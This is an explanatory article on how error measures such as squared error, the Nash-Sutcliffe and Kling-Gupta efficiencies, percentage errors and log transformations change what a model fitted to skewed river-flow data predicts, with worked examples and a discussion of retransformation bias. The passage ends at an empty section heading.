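# How the Choice of Error Measure Decides What a Model Fitted to Skewed Data Gets Right

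## Skewed data, fitted models and the scores used to fit them

A fitted model is a formula or computer program with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, set so that its output resembles the observations. Statisticians and modellers have devised dozens of ways to measure this resemblance. When most of the observed values are small and a few are very large, the choice of measure changes the fitted model a good deal.

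In *On the use of streamflow transformations for hydrological model calibration*, Thirel, Santos and colleagues (2024) fitted one model eleven times to the same ten years of daily flows, changing only the score. The flows came from the Fecht, a river in eastern France, at Wintzenheim, and the model, GR4J, computes daily river flow from daily weather. In one fit the score compared predicted and observed flows directly. In another it compared their reciprocals (one divided by the flow), so a small error on a dry day counted heavily and a large error on a flood day hardly counted. The researchers then sorted the days into 200 groups, from the lowest observed flow to the highest, and noted which fit most often came closest to the observations in each. The fit on plain flows was often the closest for high flows, and the fit on reciprocals for low ones, though some fits also did best in ranges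 of flow they weren't designed for. Because the comparison only ranks the fits, it doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a different one.

In an earlier trial, described in *Evaluation of Different Performance Criteria for Calibrating Conceptual Hydrological Models*, Wöhling, Samaniego and Kumar (2011) fitted a model with 53 parameters to nine years of daily flow. The data came from the Goldersbach, a small German catchment (the area of land that drains to one point on a river). The parameter values that did best on squared errors slightly favoured the peaks and performed very well overall. Those that did best on the logarithms of the flows, a common choice for people interested in dry periods, produced relatively large errors in the total volume of water, and the simulated flows tended to vary too little.

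### How an optimiser uses a score

GR4J has four parameters. Two are the capacities of imaginary tanks, one for water in the soil and one for water on its way to the river. The third governs the exchange of groundwater with neighbouring catchments, and the fourth sets how long rain takes to reach the river. Hydrologists can't read these values off a map, so they find them by calibration, which means fitting a model's parameters to observations.

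A search program, the optimiser, picks four parameter values, runs the model over the whole record and reduces the comparison between predicted and observed flows to a single number. Then it tries other values and keeps those that improve the number. Thirel and colleagues used a search that first screens a coarse grid of parameter values and then moves from the best of them in the direction of steepest improvement, until no further step helps. The optimiser gets information about the river only through that one number, so if doubling the predicted summer flow hardly changes it, the search does little to make summer flows accurate.

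The objective function, or objective, is the number that the optimiser improves. A performance metric is a score used to judge a model. The same formula can serve as both, as Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metrics that matter*. An engineer might fit a model with squared error as the objective and then check the error in yearly volume as a metric. The distinction matters because of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. An optimiser can improve a score while the qualities it was supposed to represent stay the same or get worse.

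### Terms for skewed values

Suppose a small river carries 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13 cubic metres of water per second on five successive days. The mean (the sum divided by the number of values) is 4, and the median (the middle value when they are sorted) is 2. Four of the five days fall below the mean because one flood raises it. Data like these, with most values small, a few very large and the mean well above the median, are skewed.

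The variance, here 20.8, is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 4.6 and has the same units as the flow. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the data lies, and the median is the 50th percentile. Hydrologists often use the 5th and 95th percentiles of a flow record to describe its low and high flows.

The correlation between two series runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when the points of one series plotted against the other fall on a rising straight line. Correlation alone is a poor test of a model because it ignores level and scale. If every prediction is exactly twice the observed value, the correlation is still 1.

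River flow is skewed because it cannot fall below zero but has no comparable upper limit. Between storms a river drains slowly and stays low for weeks, but a storm can multiply the flow within hours. Rainfall is even more skewed because many days have none. Incomes and sales also have a lower limit of zero, and they often change in proportion to their size. A pay rise of 5 per cent adds more to a large salary than to a small one, and a product's popularity attracts more buyers. Proportional changes like these stretch the upper end of a distribution much further than the lower.

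Most of the experimental evidence on objectives comes from rivers because nearly every river model needs calibration, the same river may interest both a flood forecaster and a water company, and long records are openly available. The CARAVAN collection of flow and weather records held 2,901 catchments, with a median record of 31 years, when Wagener and colleagues began their work; it has since passed 20,000. The models also run quickly enough for that team to carry out 18,800 calibrations. The arithmetic of the scores applies equally to incomes or sales, but the effects may differ in size from those found on rivers.

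### Four error measures

Write *z* for a prediction, *y* for the matching observation and *n* for the number of pairs. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences:

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ (*z* − *y*)²

Relative error measures the miss as a proportion of the observed value:

relative error = (*z* − *y*) / *y*

Some analysts use the ratio *z*/*y* instead. To score a whole record, one can average the absolute percentage errors. This measure is undefined when an observation is zero, which is not rare. One Australian river in the study by Wagener and colleagues was dry on more than 66 per cent of the days used for fitting.

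The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) rescales the MSE:

NSE = 1 − MSE / (variance of the observations)

The variance in the denominator is the MSE from predicting the observed mean every day. An NSE of 1 therefore means a perfect match, 0 means the model does no better than the mean, and negative values, which have no lower limit, mean it does worse. The variance is fixed for any one record, so the parameters that give the lowest MSE also give the highest NSE.

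Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, introduced the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines three comparisons:

KGE = 1 − √[(*r* − 1)² + (*α* − 1)² + (*β* − 1)²]

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and observations, *α* is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the observations (the variability ratio), and *β* is the mean of the predictions divided by the mean of the observations. All three equal 1 in a perfect model, and so does the KGE. A model that predicts the observed mean every day scores 0 on the NSE, but its KGE is 1 − √2, or about −0.41, because *β* = 1, *α* = 0 and *r* is taken as 0. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) pointed this out in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, where they warned readers who treated a KGE of zero like an NSE of zero.

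Two invented sets of predictions for the five-day river show how the four measures can part company.

| | Flow on the five days | MSE | NSE | KGE | Average relative error, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1, 1, 2, 3, 13 | | | | |
| Model A | 2, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 63% |
| Model B | 1, 1, 2, 3, 8 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 8% |

Model B is exactly right on four days and misses the flood by 5. Model A comes slightly closer on the flood but is wrong by 1 on each of the other four days. A scores better on MSE, NSE and KGE, but B has a much lower relative error, because an error of 1 on a flow of 1 is an error of 100 per cent. A water company planning for drought would want B because it gets the low flows right.

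### How the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency became the default

Nash and Sutcliffe published their score in 1970. According to *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion*, they wanted a relative index for comparing models between periods or basins. Raw MSE cannot be used for this because errors are larger for a large river than for a brook, however good the model is.

The later spread of the NSE owed a good deal to circumstance. *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology* (Melsen, Puy and colleagues, 2025) traces the history. Cheaper computing led to many new models and scores, and hydrologists needed to settle on a few scores. In 1990 a committee proposed three, including the NSE. A leading developer of SWAT, a widely used river model, adopted only the NSE from these, and the score spread with the model. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) described it as part of hydrologists' "everyday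 jargon". A 2024 conference abstract, *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models* (Melsen, Puy and Saltelli, 2024), reported from a count of publications that the NSE belonged to the culture of hydrology and did not appear in adjacent fields.

Melsen and colleagues conclude that the NSE owes its position more to tradition than to demonstrated technical superiority. In *When Are Models Useful?*, Koutsoyiannis (2025) holds that it remains the best metric for judging whether a model is appropriate, and he credits it to a culture of testing models against reality. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a field's reasons for adopting a score don't settle whether the score is good.

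This history helps explain why so few modellers defend their choice. Wagener and colleagues looked through 60 modelling studies from their own library and found that most gave little or no reason for their objective. The reasons given tended to be general, such as that the KGE is more balanced than the NSE, that everybody uses these scores, or that earlier studies used them and the results should be comparable. The sample was informal, so the proportion means little outside that library, but an earlier review of more than 60 metrics had also concluded that modellers choose them out of habit.

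Some hydrologists want to drop both scores. In "Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE" (2025), Williams argued that the scores mix up a model's accuracy with the river's variability and should be replaced by other measures. Clark, Knoben and colleagues accepted that the concerns were valid in *Comment on Williams (2025)* (2026). Practice has not changed yet. *HydroTuring*, a November 2026 paper on testing whether river models obey the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, still describes the NSE and KGE as the standard scores.

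### Why one model cannot satisfy every score

Objectives conflict only when a model fails to predict the observations exactly. If every prediction equalled its observation, the MSE and the relative error would be 0, the NSE and KGE would be 1, and the logarithms or reciprocals of the predicted flows would also match those of the observed flows.

When a model fits well, calibrating it with different scores can produce nearly the same predictions. *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026) describes two calibrations of one model on a year of hourly flows at Plynlimon, on the River Severn in Wales, one with the NSE as objective and one with the KGE. The fit was close, with an NSE of 0.914 and a KGE of 0.955, and the two series of predictions were very similar. This is only one river and one year. The NSE and KGE also share much of their arithmetic, so a score based on logarithms might still have led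 to different predictions.

Most river-flow models are imperfect because rain gauges miss storms and four parameters cannot fully describe a valley. Even a model without faults could not predict flow exactly, because its inputs do not fully determine it. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) treats the possible flows under given weather as a distribution, and the model's prediction as a summary of that distribution, such as its mean.

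A small artificial example makes the problem exact. Let *y* be a skewed quantity whose natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm is the sum of two independent parts:

ln *y* = *x* + *e*

Both parts are normal with mean 0 and variance ½. The model receives *x* as its input and has no information about *e*, so only half of the variance of the logarithm is predictable.

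| Property of *y* | Value |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0.10 |
| Median | 1 |
| Mean | 1.65 |
| 99th percentile | 10.2 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 |

About 69 per cent of the values lie below the mean, and the largest tenth make up 39 per cent of the total. The 99th percentile of *y* is roughly a hundred times the 1st.

Knowing *x* narrows the range of likely outcomes but does not determine the outcome. When *x* is 0, the middle of its distribution, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outcome are 0.19 and 5.2. The median outcome at that value of *x*, called the conditional median, is 1, and the mean, called the conditional mean, is 1.28. The model has to give a single number for *x* = 0, so it cannot give both the median and the mean.

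## Which value each error measure rewards

When *x* is 0 in the artificial example, the outcome has a mean of 1.28 and a median of 1. Which one the modeller should predict often depends on how the predictions will be used. Someone who adds up daily predictions to estimate how much water will reach a reservoir in a year needs means, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, which isn't true of medians of skewed data. A buyer who wants a figure as likely to be too high as too low needs the median, and a flood engineer may need a high percentile, such as the 90th. The modeller then needs an error measure that gives its best score to the chosen value.

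### Consistent error measures

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the condition that such a measure must meet. Write *S*(*z*, *y*) for the error when the prediction is *z* and the outcome is *y*, and E[…] for the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes in proportion to their probability. The measure is consistent for a summary *T* of the distribution, such as its mean, if

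E[*S*(*T*, *y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*z*, *y*)]

for every prediction *z* and every distribution in a stated class. It is strictly consistent if no prediction other than *T* reaches the minimum.

To show what happens when the measure and the summary don't match, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and scored three invented forecasters. The statistician knows how the values are generated and predicts the true conditional mean each day. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05.

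| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ observation | Absolute error ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Lower scores are better on all four measures. The statistician wins only on squared error, the only one that is consistent for the mean. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge but predicts whatever value the measure rewards. This forecaster scores 0.86 on absolute error, by predicting the median, and 0.75 on error relative to the prediction. On percentage error, the fourth forecaster predicts one ten-billionth every day and scores 1.00, far lower than anyone else's score. Gneiting advises naming either the summary or the error measure before anyone makes a prediction.

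### The best single prediction under each measure

Suppose the modeller in the artificial example has no input and must predict the same number for every day. The table lists the number with the lowest expected error under each of six measures. The last column gives the corresponding number for a day when the modeller knows that *x* = 0.

| Error measure | Best prediction in general | Without *x* | When *x* = 0 |
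|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (*z* − *y*)² | Mean | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| Absolute error, the size of *z* − *y* | Median | 1 | 1 |
| Squared log error, (ln *z* − ln *y*)² | Geometric mean, *e* to the power E[ln *y*] | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute percentage error, the size of (*z* − *y*)/*y* | Median after weighting outcomes by 1/*y* | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Squared percentage error, (*z* − *y*)²/*y*² | E[1/*y*] / E[1/*y*²] | 0.22 | 0.47 |
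| Squared error relative to the prediction, (*z* − *y*)²/*z*² | E[*y*²] / E[*y*] | 4.48 | 2.12 |

Without *x*, the best prediction ranges from 0.22 to 4.48, depending on the error measure. The highest is 20 times the lowest: 93 per cent of the outcomes are above 0.22, and 93 per cent are below 4.48. With *x*, the highest is about 4.5 times the lowest, so the choice of measure matters less when the inputs are more informative.

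The result for squared error takes a few lines. Multiply out the square and take the expected value of each term:

E[(*z* − *y*)²] = E[*z*² − 2*zy* + *y*²]

= *z*² − 2*z* E[*y*] + E[*y*²]

This is a curve in *z* with a single lowest point, where its slope is zero:

2*z* − 2 E[*y*] = 0

*z* = E[*y*]

For this distribution, the expected value of *y* to the power *k* is *e* to the power *k*²/2, so the mean (*k* = 1) is *z* = *e*^0.5 = 1.65. The expected squared error of any prediction equals the variance plus the prediction's squared distance from the mean. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) uses this identity to show that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean.

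For squared percentage error, divide by *y* before squaring:

E[((*z* − *y*)/*y*)²] = E[(*z*/*y* − 1)²]

= *z*² E[1/*y*²] − 2*z* E[1/*y*] + 1

Set the slope to zero again:

2*z* E[1/*y*²] − 2 E[1/*y*] = 0

*z* = E[1/*y*] / E[1/*y*²]

The expected value is *e*^0.5 = 1.65 for *k* = −1 and *e*² = 7.39 for *k* = −2, and the ratio of the first to the second is 0.22.

The constant prediction that minimizes total absolute error is the median, and counting observations is enough to show why. On the five-day river with flows of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 13, the median is 2. Raising the prediction from 2 to 3 brings it one unit closer to two of the observations and takes it one unit further from the other three, so the total error rises from 14 to 15.

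Absolute percentage error also rewards the median, but of a distribution in which each observation is weighted in proportion to 1/*y*. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that fitting a model with it is equivalent to using a weighted absolute error. In the artificial example, the weights lower the mean of ln *y* from 0 to −1, so the median of the weighted distribution is *e*^−1, or about 0.37.

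Under squared log error, the best ln *z* is the mean of ln *y*, which is 0, so the best *z* is 1. This equals the median only because ln *y* is distributed symmetrically here. Dividing each error by the prediction makes the best prediction high, because a larger *z* increases the divisor. Dividing by the observation has the opposite effect.

Each percentile has an error measure that rewards predicting it. For example, if the measure penalizes each unit of underprediction nine times as much as a unit of overprediction, the best prediction is the 90th percentile, which is 3.60 here.

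### What a fitted model converges to

A model gives a different prediction for each set of inputs, and the optimiser searches for parameters that give a low average error over the record. A fitting method that minimises an average of individual errors, as ordinary least squares does, is called an M-estimator. *Characterizing M-estimators* (Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel, 2022) connects this kind of fitting to consistency.

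Their theorem assumes a correctly specified model, meaning that exactly one set of parameters makes the output equal the chosen summary at every value of the inputs. If the error measure is strictly consistent for that summary, these parameters have the lowest expected error. This is because the correct summary minimizes the expected error at each value of *x*, so any other parameters give a higher expected error at some inputs and a lower one at none. Under standard technical conditions, the fitted parameters then approach the correct ones as the record grows.

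The converse of the theorem also holds, though it is harder to prove. If a measure leads to the correct parameters for every kind of data in a sufficiently rich class, it must be consistent for the summary. Without the richness condition, losses at some inputs might offset gains at others. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore require the model to remain valid on any subset of inputs. If it describes how income depends on years since graduation, for instance, the same parameters must hold for people who graduated within the last five years. The class must also include skewed distributions, because the mean and median of a symmetrical distribution are equal, so a measure consistent for either one would lead to the correct parameters.

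In the artificial example, the model *z* = *e*^(*a* + *x*) has one parameter, *a*. Given enough data, minimizing squared error gives *a* = 0.25, absolute error gives 0, absolute percentage error gives −0.5 and squared percentage error gives −0.75. A modeller who interpreted *a* as a physical property of the river would get four different values for it from the same data and model.

*Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) recommends estimating a model's parameters with an error measure that is consistent for the summary being predicted. Gneiting proved that some summaries, including the average of the outcomes above a given percentile, have no such measure, so a hydrologist can't get the mean of the worst 1 per cent of floods by minimising an error in that number alone. Some measures are consistent for the percentile and the tail average together. The KGE rewards no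 summary of this kind, because it compares whole series and isn't an average of daily errors. Tyralis and Papacharalampous point out that fitting with it is not M-estimation.

### Large values dominate squared error

The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data. On a real record, a fit on squared error can depend on a few days. A 20 per cent miss is an error of 20 at a flow of 100 and an error of 0.2 at a flow of 1. The squares of these errors are 400 and 0.04, so the miss at the high flow counts 10,000 times as much. It would count 100 times as much under absolute error and the same under percentage error.

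In the artificial example, with a constant prediction of 1.65, the largest 1 per cent of outcomes account for almost half of the expected squared error. In a ten-year record of daily values, 1 per cent is about 36 days. If a gauge misreads the river on a few of those days, the fitted parameters will shift towards the wrong readings.

The same thing happens when analysts average squared errors over many series whose values differ in size. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods that used 1,001 series. Chatfield found that five of the series largely determined the rankings by root mean squared error, the square root of the MSE.

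This weighting suits someone who needs the mean, because large values supply much of it. Measures that disregard size can favor predictions that are poor for the largest values. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three invented sets of predictions for areas of different size. The set that loses a lot of accuracy in the biggest area has the best average percentage error, at 1.97, while a set that does worse than the baseline only in the smallest area has the worst, at 2.5. A loss that gives more weight to large areas ranks the three sets in the opposite order.

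### Why percentage errors favour low predictions

Businesses often use percentage errors. In three surveys that Gneiting collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used the absolute percentage error and no more than 10 per cent used squared error. Squared error was much more common in academic meteorology, where 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* used it.

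When the outcome is uncertain, percentage error rewards predictions close to the low outcomes. If the quantity cannot fall below zero, a prediction that is too low can miss by at most 100 per cent, but one that is too high can miss by any amount. If the outcome is 1, a prediction of 0 has an error of 100 per cent and a prediction of 5 has an error of 400 per cent. The miss is also divided by the outcome, so a miss of a given size produces a larger percentage error when the outcome is low.

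In the artificial example, predicting the mean gives an average absolute percentage error of 197 per cent, predicting the median gives 113 per cent, and predicting the best constant, 0.37, gives 68 per cent. Predicting zero every day gives 100 per cent, so an analyst who ranked models by this measure would prefer that to predicting either the true mean or the true median.

Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, warns that choosing between prediction methods by average percentage error systematically favors methods whose predictions are too low. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows the same bias in ways of combining analysts' real stock-price forecasts. Methods that always give lower figures than the mean or median of the forecasts generally had smaller percentage errors, while methods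 that give higher figures ranked better when the error was measured relative to the prediction.

Percentage errors penalise predictions that are too high more heavily than those that are too low, though published accounts don't all agree on this. Hyndman and Koehler wrote in 2006 that percentage errors penalise positive errors more heavily, which under their definition of error (observation minus prediction) would mean predictions that are too low. Hyndman later corrected this in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on R-bloggers.

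### Alternatives to percentage error

Tofallis proposes the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to observation, ln(*z*/*y*), which counts predicting double the observed value as much as predicting half of it. In his simulations, where the scatter grew with the size of the value, the log ratio was far better than the average percentage error at selecting the right model. He also proved that minimising the squared log ratio gives a model that predicts the geometric mean. A Los Alamos report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends two related measures, the median log ratio for bias and a symmetrical percentage based on the ratio for accuracy.

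The geometric mean is lower than the mean whenever outcomes vary, so the log ratio is a poor choice for someone who needs totals. Small values also cause problems. Hodson (2022) points out in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)* that a logarithmic scale puts 0.001 as far below 1 as 1,000 is above it. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and replacing zeros with a small positive number works only if zeros and near-zeros are fairly rare.

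Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the forecasts' average absolute error by the average absolute error, over the fitting period, of a naive method that repeats the previous value. A MASE below 1 means the forecasts have smaller errors, on average, than the naive method had in that period. Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three ordinary series, including monthly returns on Disney shares and sales of a lubricant, and only the MASE avoided infinite or undefined results on all three.

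*Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods on simulated data, had the same problem with percentage errors. On one of its eight types of series, every example contained a zero, so the average percentage error was undefined. On another type, a method that repeats the value from one season earlier ranked first by percentage error, ahead of Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3. AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method, ranked first by MASE for all series of 48 or more observations.

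Davydenko and Fildes (2013) raise two objections to the MASE in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*. Dividing by a small benchmark error can produce an extreme value, and taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios favours the benchmark. Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one product and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, which makes the method look worse than the benchmark. Davydenko and Fildes use a weighted geometric mean instead, which is 1 here if the weights are equal.

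They applied it to 412 products of a European maker of household goods, where experts had adjusted 4,779 statistical sales forecasts by hand. The adjustments seemed to have helped when judged by the median percentage error, but to have done harm when judged by the average percentage error, even without its most extreme values. On the geometric measure, they had helped on average. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends the MASE on a different ground, which is that it suits the standard statistical test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several rival measures don't.

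These arguments concern comparisons across many series. Within one series, the MASE divides every error by the same number, so minimizing it gives the same parameters as minimizing absolute error, and the target is still the median. For the Australian river that was dry on most days, the best constant prediction by either measure would be zero.

### Two measures for the same summary can disagree

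Squared error is one of infinitely many measures that are consistent for the mean. Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, they all have the form

*φ*(*y*) − *φ*(*z*) − *φ*′(*z*)(*y* − *z*)

where *φ* is a convex function (its graph curves upwards) and *φ*′ is its slope. Taking *φ*(*y*) = *y*² gives squared error. Taking *φ*(*y*) = −ln *y* gives *y*/*z* − ln(*y*/*z*) − 1, a measure called QLIKE, which economists use for forecasts of market volatility.

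In the artificial example without *x*, the mean, 1.65, scores best under both measures. But the measures rank two wrong predictions, 0.9 and 2.5, differently. Under squared error, 0.9 scores better because it is 0.75 away from the mean, while 2.5 is 0.85 away. QLIKE depends on ratios, so 2.5 scores better because it is about one and a half times the mean, while 0.9 is only about half of it.

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which such disagreements disappear. Both models must be correctly specified, their parameters must be free of estimation error, and one model must use all the information the other uses. The ranking by squared error then holds under every measure that is consistent for the mean. If any condition fails, the ranking may change with the measure, and river models are unlikely to meet the first two.

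The disagreement also affects fitting. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is *x*² plus noise, where *x* has mean 1 and variance 1, and the forecaster wrongly fits a straight line. Patton derives the best line under several measures, all consistent for the mean.

| Measure used for fitting | Fitted line | At *x* = −1 (true mean 1) | At *x* = 3 (true mean 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | *z* = 2*x* | −2 | 6 |
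| More weight on errors at low predictions | *z* = 0.75 + *x* | −0.25 | 3.75 |
| More weight on errors at high predictions | *z* = −3 + 4*x* | −7 | 9 |

None of the lines can follow the curve everywhere, so the error measure determines where the fit is good. If the model had been correctly specified, all three measures would have given the same parameters.

Patton found the same sensitivity in forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff did better than a panel of professional forecasters, who did better than consumers in a University of Michigan survey. The ranking switched under other measures for the mean that penalise overprediction or underprediction more heavily. He therefore accepts Gneiting's advice to tell forecasters the exact measure in advance, but argues that naming only the summary is generally not enough. Even when the measure is known, fitting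 with it isn't always best on a short record, because another measure may give slightly biased parameters that vary much less from sample to sample.

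## Fitting on logarithms, roots and other transformed scales

River modellers who want more accurate low flows often apply a function such as the logarithm or square root to the predicted and observed flows before computing squared error. Thirel and colleagues list nearly 30 publications that use such transformations. The reasons they quote from these papers are mostly about weight, for example to put "more weight on low flow". A transformation changes how much each day's error counts, but it also changes which summary of the possible outcomes gets the best score.

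### How a transformation weights the errors

Write *g* for the transformation and *g*′ for its slope. If the prediction *z* is close to the observation *y*, the graph of *g* between them is nearly a straight line, so

*g*(*z*) − *g*(*y*) ≈ *g*′(*y*) × (*z* − *y*)

and, after squaring both sides,

(*g*(*z*) − *g*(*y*))² ≈ *g*′(*y*)² × (*z* − *y*)²

For small errors, squared error on the new scale is ordinary squared error multiplied by a weight, the square of the transformation's slope. The natural logarithm has slope 1/*y*, so the weight is 1/*y*². The square root has slope 1/(2√*y*), so the weight is 1/(4*y*).

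The last column of the table compares two days on which the model misses by 20 per cent, one with a flow of 100 and one with a flow of 1.

| Scale | Weight on a small squared error | Miss at a flow of 100, relative to the miss at a flow of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Square, *y*² | 4*y*² | 100,000,000 times as much |
| Plain flow, *y* | 1 | 10,000 times |
| Square root, √*y* | 1/(4*y*) | 100 times |
| Power 0.2 | 0.04/*y*^1.6 | 6.3 times |
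| Logarithm | 1/*y*² | The same |
| Reciprocal, 1/*y* | 1/*y*⁴ | One ten-thousandth |

These weights can reverse the ranking of two models. For the five-day river, Model A had a higher NSE than Model B, 0.81 against 0.76. When NSE is calculated on logarithms, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.95.

The weighting formula is inaccurate for large errors. If the observation is 100 and the prediction is 105, the squared log error is 0.0024 and the formula gives 0.0025. Predictions of 200 and 50 both have a squared log error of 0.48, but the formula gives 1 for the prediction of 200 and 0.25 for the prediction of 50.

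### Which value a transformed fit rewards

Predicting the mean on a given scale minimizes expected squared error on that scale. A model fitted to *g*(*y*) with squared error therefore estimates the mean of *g*(*y*), and converting that estimate back to the original units usually does not give the mean of *y*.

For a power transformation, *g*(*y*) = *y*^*λ*, the best constant prediction satisfies

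*z*^*λ* = E[*y*^*λ*]

In the artificial example, the right-hand side is *e*^(*λ*²/2). Taking the *λ*-th root of both sides leaves

*z* = *e*^(*λ*/2)

As *λ* approaches zero, *z* approaches 1, which is also the best prediction on the log scale. The last column below is for a model that receives the input *x* and predicts *z* = *e*^(*a* + *x*), with *a* fitted on the scale in question.

| Scale | *λ* | Best constant prediction | Error in the long-run mean, with *x* known |
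|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 2.72 | 28% too high |
| Plain flow | 1 | 1.65 | None |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1.28 | 12% too low |
| Power 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 18% too low |
| Logarithm | – | 1 | 22% too low |
| Reciprocal | −1 | 0.61 | 39% too low |

The weights alone do not determine these values. Squared percentage error weights every squared error by exactly 1/*y*², and squared log error does approximately the same when errors are small. Yet the best constant prediction is 0.22 under squared percentage error and 1 under squared log error, because the outcomes in the example are so scattered that most errors are large. If the variance of ln *y* were 0.01, a scatter of about 10 per cent, the two best predictions would differ by only 1.5 per cent.

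### Retransformation bias

The 22 per cent shortfall is an example of retransformation bias, the error in the mean that appears when a modeller fits on a transformed scale and converts back. In the example, ln *y* = *x* + *e*, where *e* is the unpredictable part. Fitting on logarithms gives the correct mean of ln *y*, which is *x*. Converting back gives exp(*x*), which is the conditional median of *y*.

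The conditional mean is higher than the median because a positive error on the log scale adds more water than a negative error of the same size removes. When *x* = 0, a log error of +0.7 raises the flow from 1 to about 2, and a log error of −0.7 lowers it to about 0.5. The conditional mean is 1.28 times the median for every value of *x*. Over a long record, the predictions average 1.28 and the flows average 1.65.

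A reservoir manager who adds up these predictions will plan for 22 per cent too little water, but someone who needs the median can use them without correction.

If the errors on the log scale are normal with variance *s*², multiplying every prediction by *e*^(*s*²/2) restores the mean. Here *s*² is ½, so the factor is *e*^0.25 = 1.28.

Duan (1983) proposed a correction, called smearing, for errors whose distribution is unknown. For a model fitted on logarithms, the modeller takes each residual *r* (the observed logarithm minus the predicted one), converts it back and averages the results:

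factor = (1/*n*) × Σ *e*^*r*

Suppose the observed flow was half the prediction on one day, equal to it on another and twice it on a third. The log residuals average zero, so the fit looks unbiased on the log scale. The ratios ½, 1 and 2 average 1.17, so the modeller multiplies the predictions by 1.17 to correct for bias on the original scale.

Other transformations need a different calculation. If a model is fitted to square roots and its residuals average zero, the modeller squares the predicted root and adds the average squared residual. This correction adds a fixed amount of flow instead of multiplying by a factor, so it changes predictions proportionally more on dry days.

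The correction can be small. R4DS's *Aside on log transformations*, a note from an online data-science learning group, gives smearing factors of 1.008 to 1.049 for four models fitted to one data set. If the errors were lognormal, these factors would imply a typical scatter of 13 to 31 per cent around the prediction. Smearing improved one model, a random forest. In a deep boosted-tree model, it slightly reduced the absolute error but slightly increased the squared error.

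### What the corrections cannot repair

Both corrections apply one factor to every prediction, which is right only if the log errors have the same distribution for all inputs. Ai and Norton (2000) warn that ignoring unequal spread in these errors can substantially bias both the estimated mean and the estimated effect of an input on it.

Suppose the log errors are normal, with variance 0.2 on the drier half of days and 0.8 on the wetter half. The right correction factors are 1.11 for dry days and 1.49 for wet ones. Smearing over the whole record gives a single factor of 1.30, which makes the dry-day predictions 17 per cent too high and the wet-day predictions 13 per cent too low. If the wetter half supplies more than about 57 per cent of the water, the predicted yearly total is also too low.

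The evidence from health spending is mixed. In Duan's test on medical expenditures, smearing could do better than corrections that assume a particular distribution, even when the data nearly fitted the assumption. Duan, Manning and Morris (1983) compared models of the demand for medical care by fitting them to part of an experimental data set and forecasting the rest. A model with a smearing-type factor had a lower mean squared forecast error than simpler ones, but the data also fitted its distributional assumptions more closely, so the factor may not explain all of the improvement.

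*Estimating the Effects of Covariates on Health Expenditures* tested how accurately methods estimate the change in expected spending when a patient's characteristics change, and found that the smearing models often used by health economists did not perform well. A characteristic that widens the spread of log spending raises mean spending even if average log spending stays the same. Smearing misses this effect when it multiplies every patient's prediction by the same factor. A method can therefore forecast total spending well and still misstate the effect of an insurance plan.

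When records are short, sampling error in the fitted log prediction also causes an upward bias after conversion back from logarithms, and this bias is largest at the edge of the data. *Estimating constituent loads* (Cohn, DeLong and colleagues, 1989), a study of how to estimate the material that rivers carry, recommends an estimator that removes the bias if the straight-line model on the log scale is correct. Simpler estimators often perform badly with small samples and at high flows, when a river carries much of its load.

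Multiplying the output by a factor also leaves the parameters unchanged. If fitting on logarithms has produced a soil tank that drains realistically in summer but too slowly in floods, multiplying the output by 1.28 makes the flood peak larger, but the peak still comes too late. In a river model, the factor also adds water that never passed through the tanks.

### Keeping the mean without converting back

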